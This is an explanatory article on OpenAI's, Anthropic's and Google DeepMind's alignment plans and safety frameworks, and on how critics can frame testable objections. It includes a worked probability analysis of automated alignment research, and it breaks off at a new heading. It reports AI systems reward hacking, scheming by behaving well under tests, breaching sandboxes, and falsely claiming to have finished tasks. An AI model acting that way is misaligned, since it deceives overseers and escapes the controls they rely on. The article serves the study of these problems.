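# Testable criticisms of AI companies' alignment plans, and what outsiders can demand

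## What the companies say they will do

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. For example, if a user asks an aligned assistant to free up space on a company server, it will delete the temporary files, ask before changing anything else, and stop when the user tells it to. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have all published alignment plans, which describe how they will keep future, more capable models aligned.

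The companies need plans because developers train a large model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and then have to find out how it behaves. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later, reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model for the results of its actions. For example, a coding model attempts the same programming task many times, and training makes the kind of attempt that passes an automatic check more likely.

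A model can pass a check without doing the intended task. In reward hacking, it earns the reward this way, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. Scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden objective, is more serious. For instance, the model might behave perfectly whenever it recognises a safety test and act on the objective only after release. A reward hack usually leaves a broken program that somebody can find, but a scheming model would try to keep its overseers from finding anything. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against most other faults.

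Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model asked whether 391 is a prime number may first write that 17 times 23 is 391, and then answer no. Developers can also use a monitor, often another AI model, to check the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a remark that editing the tests would be quicker than fixing the program. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

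### Alignment plans and safety frameworks

An alignment plan explains how a company will make a model safe, while a safety framework sets out what the company does when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and has counted twelve companies that have a framework. Anthropic was the first, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

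OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, which made stronger safeguards a requirement. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

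None of this explains how to train a model that won't use such skills against its developers' wishes. A company could follow its framework exactly and still see its alignment plan fail, or it could have an excellent alignment plan but no rule requiring it to stop when the plan falls behind. Criticism that treats the two documents as one tends to miss the problems in both.

The frameworks change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, though the company still applied that framework to Astra two weeks later. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In 2025, Meta published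 its Frontier AI Framework and xAI published its Risk Management Framework.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the nearest thing to a current plan. It has four layers: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model inside an isolated computing environment), safeguards that block dangerous actions or outputs, and monitoring. OpenAI applies them across three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

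For the first layer, OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, a public description of good behaviour. The October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means working out what users, developers and OpenAI want and value when a literal reading of the instructions might miss it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect this version, and that it is still exploring training methods to help models internalise the principles. The Model Spec is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's training produces the behaviour it describes.

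The other layers are there in case the first fails. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of the isolated environments. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Before employees may use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can catch it when it acts unsafely. Employees can then run it with access to the internet and company systems, while monitors cover every internal use involving tools. For public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, reviews the alerts from internal use, and has outside parties test the model. OpenAI has also published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

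OpenAI has reason not to rely on one layer of protection. In July 2026, one of its systems under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitoring caught what sandboxing had failed to prevent, as layered protection is meant to do, but the monitors could tell what this model was doing. Extra layers add protection only if they fail independently, and a model that learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning would weaken the monitoring and also make it look better in tests than it was.

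OpenAI's plans are less settled on how much of the work it will hand to future AI systems. In a 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said its goal was a near-human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would help align its more capable successors. The company now writes more cautiously about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves and use the gains to improve themselves further. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be safe. Neither position rules out giving AI systems a large share of the research with people in charge. By mid-November OpenAI had also rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High for AI self-improvement.

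On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. The proposal is not yet binding on anyone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would agree on common measures of progress, including perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. They would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal bears directly on the company's plan because OpenAI's leaders accept that even a system built to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

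### Anthropic

Anthropic spreads its plan over several documents. The main one is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a safety framework whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February, created two companion documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for future safety work, and the Risk Reports, according to Anthropic (2026), quantify risk across all its deployed models. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that the rewrite also abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

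Anthropic uses a written "constitution" of principles to guide its models in training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that the company is also improving its pre-training data and its RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. Fixing the environments addresses a cause of reward hacking, since an environment with a faulty check teaches the model to exploit the fault. Anthropic also assesses whether a significant new algorithm would make a model less safe or harder to monitor before adding the algorithm to training.

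Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fullest outline of testing and monitoring. Anthropic reviews a model before internal deployment (use within the company) and carries out an alignment assessment. Much of its monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that automated systems check records of what models have already done. It also uses blocking measures, including protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an action by a model in internal use. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is sensible because checking records afterwards can help with damage that people can still undo, but irreversible damage has to be prevented.

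The safeguards for public release mostly address a different danger, which is people misusing a model. In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of planned protection against misuse, mainly misuse involving weapons of mass destruction: limits on who gets access, classifiers that filter prompts and answers in real time, slower but more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). These protections may work well against misuse without addressing misalignment.

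Anthropic comes closest to promising specific safety work by a specific date in its roadmap. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal, set in February 2026, was to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. An outsider could in principle check this goal, although Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the subject was misuse of biological weapons knowledge, which is not closely related to alignment.

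Anthropic says it redacts the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), partly to protect intellectual property and partly to keep details of its defences from attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the full text. Since April the trust can also request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Zvi objects that Anthropic has promised to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI are more favourable. They prefer candour about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but they worry that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

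Anthropic uses AI systems in research and development, and its August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. The policy sets a threshold for AI that sharply accelerates AI progress. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant a doubling in the pace of overall capability gains, a higher bar than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In a filing for its share offering, the company warned that it may soon reach this threshold, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. The company is considering a further change to the policy to preserve human control.

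Under a limit already in place, Anthropic will keep any model that advances the frontier out of research on its successors for 14 days after training, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This gives people some time to examine the model before it helps build the next one. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how quickly they can find a well-hidden fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he thinks safe AI is possible at a careful enough pace, and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

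### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's alignment plan is a long research paper from April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches capable people across most mental work. The paper describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model through robust training and amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge alone. The second is to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The company would treat the model much like an employee it cannot trust, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. According to the paper, AI systems may have to take over more of the safety work if research speeds up greatly, but building an automated safety researcher is not the plan's main aim.

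Google DeepMind's newer *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. It is based on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without additional protection. In its summary, Google DeepMind says it will detect when a model reaches such a level at any stage of its life, prepare mitigation plans in advance, and involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1 merged the risk areas for misalignment and automated machine-learning research. The two belong together, since a model that can do such research unaided also has the best opportunity to tamper with its successors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin, with most questions still left to the company's internal judgement and little accountability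 to outsiders.

### What the plans take for granted

Each part of these plans works only if some assumption about models, or about the people overseeing them, is true. The companies state some of these assumptions and leave others implicit.

| Element of the plan | Where it appears | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards written principles | OpenAI, Anthropic | The model adopts the principles and does more than imitate them where training rewards it |
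| Repairing RL environments and data | Anthropic | Developers find the exploitable faults before a model learns from them |
| Tests before each wider use | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, even when the model can recognise a test |
| Monitoring of what models do | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | A model cannot do serious harm without leaving signs that a monitor can read |
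| Sandboxes and blocking measures | OpenAI, Anthropic | The barriers hold, or people notice a breach in time to stop the harm |
| Amplified oversight | Google DeepMind | People with AI help can tell good work from bad on questions beyond their own ability |
| AI help with alignment research | All three, to differing degrees | The assisting models do honest and competent work, and people can check it |
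| Capability thresholds | All three safety frameworks | The company measures a dangerous ability before the ability causes harm |

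## What makes a criticism of a plan testable

A criticism of a plan is testable if the critic states which assumption they think is false and what observation would prove the criticism wrong. A critic who says only that an assumption could be false gives the company nothing to answer. For example, "monitoring won't work" could mean that monitors miss a tenth of bad actions today, or that they will miss the one that matters in five years, and testing each claim requires different evidence.

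### Rewriting "they have no plan"

In late 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research non-profit, praised OpenAI for publishing a plan and challenged its rivals to do the same. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, MIRI reported co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's impression that Anthropic and DeepMind "don't have a plan at all". MIRI argued that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice when new information contradicts them.

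That complaint was easy to test, because either company could answer it by publishing a plan. The post's author agreed in the comments that people should mark MIRI down if it had guessed wrong. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since published a good deal. Yet in November 2026 Zvi's *AI #195* still had a section called "There Is No Plan", in which he invited any AI company with a better one to tell him about it. Since published documents now exist, the complaint must mean something else, and until somebody says what, a company can reply by pointing to its website.

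A more precise meaning of "testable" comes from a comment under MIRI's challenge. OpenAI's 2022 plan was to build AI systems that would help with alignment research, which the commenter called a "meta-plan". He wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could show them to be false, and set up a way to check the predictions and change course. OpenAI conceded in the plan that any model capable enough to help might already be too dangerous, but the commenter thought the plan gave no way to find out whether that was so. His point can be written in six parts, and any other criticism of a plan can be written the same way.

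| Part | What it has to contain | "They have no plan", rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| The plan's own words | A quotation or close paraphrase, with its date | In August 2022 OpenAI wrote that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned" |
| Key assumption | Something that must be true for the plan to work | OpenAI will notice that a research model is too dangerous before relying on it |
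| Objection | A reason to think the assumption false or unsupported | OpenAI has not fixed any test result that would make it stop using such a model |
| Refuting observation | Something that could turn up and would prove the objection wrong | A document that fixed such a result before the model began work, and a record of the test |
| Who holds the data | The people who could look | OpenAI |
| Demand | The smallest disclosure that would let others look | Publish the stopping rule in advance and the test result afterwards |

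If OpenAI has the document, it could quickly refute this objection. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework only partly answer it, because they concern what a model can do. Whether a capable model is too dangerous to use also depends on how well aligned it is, so a full answer would also need a stopping rule based on alignment test results.

How a company can answer a critic depends on whether the critic calls an assumption false or merely unsupported. The company can answer "unsupported" by producing its evidence, but it can answer "false" only if that evidence also supports the assumption.

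### What a letter grade leaves out

The best-known outside verdicts on the companies are letter grades. For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 4 June. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The grades were worst for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most severe AI failures. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in that area, and Google DeepMind received a D, according to the institute's table.

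Nobody outside the panel can say what Anthropic would have to show to prove that it deserved a B, because each reviewer weighted the indicators at their own discretion, and the institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition. It may have behaved worse, or the reviewers may have learned more or given more weight to something it does badly, and outsiders can't tell which from the average. How much a company discloses also affects its grade. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs, and recommends them mainly for comparing how companies govern themselves.

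Some of the institute's recommendations come much closer to testable criticism. The institute says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Google DeepMind could refute that by naming the body and its powers. The institute also told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees use a model widely. OpenAI's November plan calls for tests before wide internal use, and dated test records would show whether the company follows the plan.

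Measured rates are easier to check than grades. In December the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of 62.8 per cent. Anyone with the scenarios could repeat the measurement and might get a different number. But a rate tests a plan only if it bears on something the plan assumes. Gemini's rate would refute a claim that training had removed reward hacking from that model. Astra's low rate would not show that OpenAI's plan works, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them.

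### Sorting Lermen's six objections

In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Simon Lermen criticises what he calls superalignment, the idea that AI systems could do much of the work of aligning their successors. He was responding to the philosopher Will MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. MacAskill thinks sudden, large leaps in AI now look unlikely, so people may have a period when they can use vast amounts of AI labour for alignment.

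Lermen replies that gradual progress is only the first of several things that have to go right. The AI systems must also be good at alignment research during that period, and people must be able to specify the objectives and verify the results. The problem must be solvable by this sort of work, and others must not build a dangerous system in the meantime. He gives no probabilities, but as an illustration, five independent conditions with an 80 per cent chance each would all hold only about a third of the time. The real conditions are probably not independent, which could raise or lower the combined probability.

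His six objections differ a great deal in how far anyone can test them.

| Lermen's objection | Testable? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A very fast jump to superhuman AI is still possible | Later | A long interval between AI that can do AI research alone and AI far beyond human ability |
| AI will speed up capabilities research before it can help much with alignment | Now | Company records showing that alignment teams gain at least as much from AI help |
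| Nobody has agreed what the AI alignment researchers would do | Now | A published list of research tasks, with a way of grading results that deliberate cheating does not defeat |
| Alignment may need breakthroughs far beyond human ability | Not as he states it | Nothing yet, since by his account we are far from knowing how to recognise a solution |
| Most companies won't use the time for alignment | Later | What companies do with their staff and computing power once the period arrives |
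| The plan may do harm by reassuring worried people | Not as he states it | Knowledge of what companies and governments would have done without the plan |

The objection about capabilities research is the most useful of these because companies could start collecting the evidence today. Lermen expects AI to help with capabilities first, partly because people can specify and verify that work more easily. This also makes gains in capabilities research easier to measure than gains in alignment research, so a fair comparison needs alignment tasks that both sides have agreed on beforehand.

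Lermen compares the need for breakthroughs to digging at a site that may have bedrock under the sand or may be sand all the way down. Each success could be just more sand, and each failure could mean only that people need to dig for longer. But an experiment could refute his narrower suggestion that a language model may be unable to fully interpret another model of similar ability. The worry about reassurance may well be right, and a government could reasonably consider it, but no disclosure by a company would answer it.

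Lermen also complains that supporters of superalignment don't publish plans specific enough to criticise. He wants them to explain why they expect the period to exist and why they think their conditions will hold. A commenter replied that Lermen had not engaged with a strong version of the plan. The commenter said we should judge a plan's quality by assuming that the company is really trying to make it work and has some lead over its rivals. On that assumption, he dismissed the objections about capabilities coming first and about breakthroughs. It is hard to see how good intentions and a lead would answer the objection about breakthroughs, since neither makes a problem easier. They would be a much better answer to the charge that companies will waste the time. The commenter agreed with Lermen that the proposals for what the AI researchers should do are very poor, but his main worry was the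 human labour needed to catch mistakes in AI-made research.

Lermen accepted that some of his arguments were about what companies are doing, not about the best version of the plan. Both are worth judging. Judging the best version can show whether the idea could work, but not whether a given company will carry it out, and a critic who fills the gaps in a plan ends up testing his own additions. A sensible compromise is to read the company's words as favourably as possible and object to any gap in the plan. The company can then refute the objection by filling the gap.

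### OpenAI's 2022 plan, four years later

Old criticisms are useful because some of their predictions have had time to fail. OpenAI's 2022 plan aimed to build an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment research than people. The plan relied on the claim that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a detailed criticism, made several predictions about how the plan would go.

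One critic predicted that any assistant good at alignment research would be good at AI research in general, and that commercial pressure would push companies to use it for everything. That looks right, since OpenAI and Anthropic now assess their general models for how much they speed up AI research. The critic also expected capabilities to gain more than alignment, but these assessments can't settle that because they don't compare the two.

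Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had anticipated this problem in a March 2022 post. He wrote that machine-learning research might already be getting automated by the time an assistant contributed much to alignment. He thought this would happen anyway, so building the assistant would not change the overall pace. He and the critic therefore agreed on much of the forecast but disagreed about whether it made the plan a bad one. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the criticism, Leike also expected automation to make it much easier to move computing power to alignment whenever the alignment techniques fell short. OpenAI's records of computing use could show whether the company has moved computing power in this way.

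The critic doubted that evaluation would be easy enough for the plan to work, pointing out that experts disagree about which alignment research has been valuable. Recent evidence mostly supports this doubt. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems' outputs on very hard tasks are quite often extremely misleading, though this rests mainly on one researcher's experience with two Claude models. Zvi reports that scores on TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of how well models judge AI safety research, have been falling over time when one shortcut is removed, in some cases to below chance. The models may be getting worse at recognising good research, or the answer key may contain opinions that other experts would reject. In the second case, the benchmark is a poor measure of the models' judgement, but it supports the critic's point that experts disagree.

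The criticism's worst scenario has not happened. Its author thought it quite plausible that within a few years OpenAI would fix most of the visible problems in language models, declare the work finished and scale up a system that only appeared aligned. The visible problems remain, as July's break-in at Hugging Face showed, but the scenario could still happen if they disappear.

The plan's assumptions are also out of date. In a passage quoted by the blogger dmm (2022), OpenAI reasoned that language models are not independent agents and don't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research. OpenAI's models now work as agents, and its employees use them with internet access. The commenter under MIRI's challenge wanted OpenAI to watch for this kind of change.

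### An objection that may be testable only too late

Yudkowsky and Soares have an objection that is harder to put in testable form. According to Lermen's summary of their book, they accept that AI systems can probably help with some interpretability work (research into what happens inside a model). But they think an AI able to do all the alignment work would have to be superhuman, and would already be too dangerous to trust.

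The direct test is to build such a system and rely on its work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people would find out through a disaster. If nothing goes wrong, that is weak evidence that they were mistaken, because the system might have been less capable than people thought, or it might be hostile and behaving well until it can act without being stopped.

Indirect evidence can come earlier. The objection would be much weaker if models well below the danger thresholds began to solve alignment problems that people had failed to solve for years, and people could confirm the solutions, because useful help would have arrived before the danger. It would be stronger if one model after another crossed a danger threshold while still giving only minor help with alignment. The commenter under MIRI's challenge feared the second pattern, where a company keeps building more capable models, each time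 hoping that the next will be capable enough to help.

Even without a decisive test, the objection can justify precautions. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* points out that the companies would be using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty. That is a good reason to require a company to say, before it hands the work over, what evidence of trustworthiness it would accept, and to begin with tasks whose results people can check and undo. The objection does not show that the system will probably be hostile. Someone who wants a permanent ban needs further arguments, including an answer to the worry that less careful developers would carry on.

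### Who has to prove what

One fair complaint about asking critics for refuting observations is that the companies hold most of the evidence, decide which outsiders see it, and can leave a well-made objection unanswered for years. OpenAI's answers to a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey show how much control this gives a company. Before the release of its o3 model, no outside tester had continuous access for more than about three weeks. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they found in that period, and OpenAI had the final say over the contents of the system card, its public safety report on the model. Letting critics speak only when they had proof would therefore benefit OpenAI.

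Safety engineers put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works in a safety case, a structured argument that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer states the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. In one example, the objective is to keep the system's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

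Under this rule, critics must still make their criticisms testable by saying what evidence would change their minds, but the developer has to produce that evidence. If OpenAI published nothing about when it would stop using a research model, that would not prove the objection in the first table, because the company might have a good stopping rule that it has not published. But OpenAI could not then ask anyone to trust the plan because of that rule.

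Putting the burden on developers has problems too. Some engineers argue that safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work. They also say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems. Critics could exploit this by demanding proof that no company could supply, so they should have to name evidence that would satisfy them. A company may also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, as Anthropic says of details that could help attackers. An independent reviewer could then examine the evidence and report whether it contains the refuting observation.

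## Letting AI systems do the alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set a four-year deadline for its plan to have AI systems do alignment research. A new team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever hoped to work out by then how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Leike later moved to Anthropic and still defends using AI for this research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well.

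In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed criticism of letting AI systems do alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that a company could follow this plan and release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe, even if none of the AI systems had tried to deceive anyone.

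### How the handover would work

Bowkis and colleagues start from a simplified version of the plan. A company has an AI system, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and people are satisfied that it isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on aligning a more capable successor, Agent 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into one estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, and Agent 1 helps assess Agent 2. In each later round, Agent N produces much of the evidence that Agent N+1 is safe.

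People do less of the research in each round. In an early round, the agents might run experiments, build test environments and look through records of a model's behaviour, while people choose the questions and write the final assessment. In a later round, the agents might also invent the research methods, choose the measures of success and draft the assessment. People would then read the agents' reports, much as a funding body reads reports from the researchers it pays.

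Supporters of the plan hope that each successor will be only slightly more capable than the system studying it, so that the research never becomes too hard for the system doing it. But if people assess Agent 1 badly, their mistake affects the next round, because Agent 1 goes on to assess Agent 2. The people approving Agent 1 therefore need to know both whether it is scheming and whether they will be able to judge its research.

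Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that AI-made alignment research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody has noticed. The plan could also fail because Agent 0 is a schemer and sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a way to align Agent 1 and everybody knows it, but they set those possibilities aside. They grant for the sake of argument that the companies' models are honest, and dispute only the assumption that people can tell whether the AI-made evidence, taken as a whole, is right.

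### Research that people judge badly

The argument depends on Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

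People can train a model to do a fuzzy task if their own judgement on it is reliable. Hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes something a photograph of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can teach a model to do it. If human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, a model trained on that judgement learns the mistakes too.

Alignment research includes many tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely test a possibly hostile model by giving it the chance to do great harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how far a good result on the substitute applies to the real model. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, can usually score a model on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and try again.

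Even tasks that look well defined require judgement calls. An agent that searches another model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test situation and how to interpret what the model does. Together, these choices determine how strong the evidence of safety is when the agent finds nothing, even though each may seem minor.

Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light waves travelled through an ether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because the observation that exposes an over-optimistic safety assessment might be a catastrophe. Their argument depends heavily on this claim. If a model whose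 safety was overrated usually failed first in small ways that people could repair, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, alignment would be much more like ordinary science, but a scheming model would have a reason to avoid small failures.

### Why AI-made errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make mistakes too, so the critics need a reason to expect worse from AI. They give five, and the most persuasive is about training. If developers reward research that human reviewers approve of, training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Reviewers would find fewer mistakes over time, but they could not tell whether the research was getting better or the remaining mistakes were getting harder to see.

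A second problem is that copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake. Human research groups differ more, so one group may notice what another missed. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will catch fewer mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Reviewers may not think to look for such strange mistakes, but they may also find them easier to notice than familiar ones. Finally, a solution for superintelligence might rest on arguments that people cannot follow. That would make review impossible, but it is a worry about later rounds of the plan.

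Current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 per cent of the time. They accept that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. The figures are therefore evidence that AI-made research will contain errors, but not that reviewers will miss them.

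### Ten good results and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If this theory of model behaviour is wrong, all ten may mislead in the same direction.

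An example with illustrative numbers, which do not come from Bowkis and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance, before any research, that the new model is scheming. Ten studies then test for scheming, and all ten come out favourable. Each study was certain to come out favourable if the model is safe, and had a 50 per cent chance of doing so if it is scheming.

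If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. A safe model passes with a probability of 1. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the probability of scheming is now:

(1/1,024) ÷ (1 + 1/1,024) = 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case all ten studies come out favourable whatever the model is like. A scheming model then passes all ten with a probability of 0.2 + (0.8 × 1/1,024), or about 0.201. The probability of scheming becomes:

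0.201 ÷ (1 + 0.201), or about 17 per cent.

The ten results are identical in both cases, but the risk is about 170 times higher in the second. Adding studies of the same kind hardly reduces that risk.

| Number of favourable studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming with a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
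| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 17% |

One more study that did not depend on the assumption would help much more than the last ninety in the table. If it were as accurate as the others and also came out favourable, the risk would fall from 17 per cent to about 9 per cent. Testing the assumption would also help. If tests reduced the chance that it was false from 20 to 2 per cent, the ten original studies would leave a risk of about 2 per cent.

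In a real assessment, nobody would know that the right figure was 20 per cent, and estimating it would be another fuzzy task. Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others are hidden. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled out this possibility would become unreliable at once. Asking an agent to select the few most important papers would not solve the problem, because people would then have to trust its selection.

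Human research has this problem too, and safety engineers already have some tools for it, including diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The calculation shows the danger of counting AI researchers' studies as though separate teams had produced them, but it is not an argument against using those researchers.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can mark and hope the skill transfers to tasks they can't, but that transfer is hard to measure when nobody can mark the results. They could also improve human judgement with aids such as debate between AI systems, an approach that Google DeepMind's plan relies on. Existing versions of these aids do not handle connected pieces of uncertain evidence well.

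### Where the agents beat people

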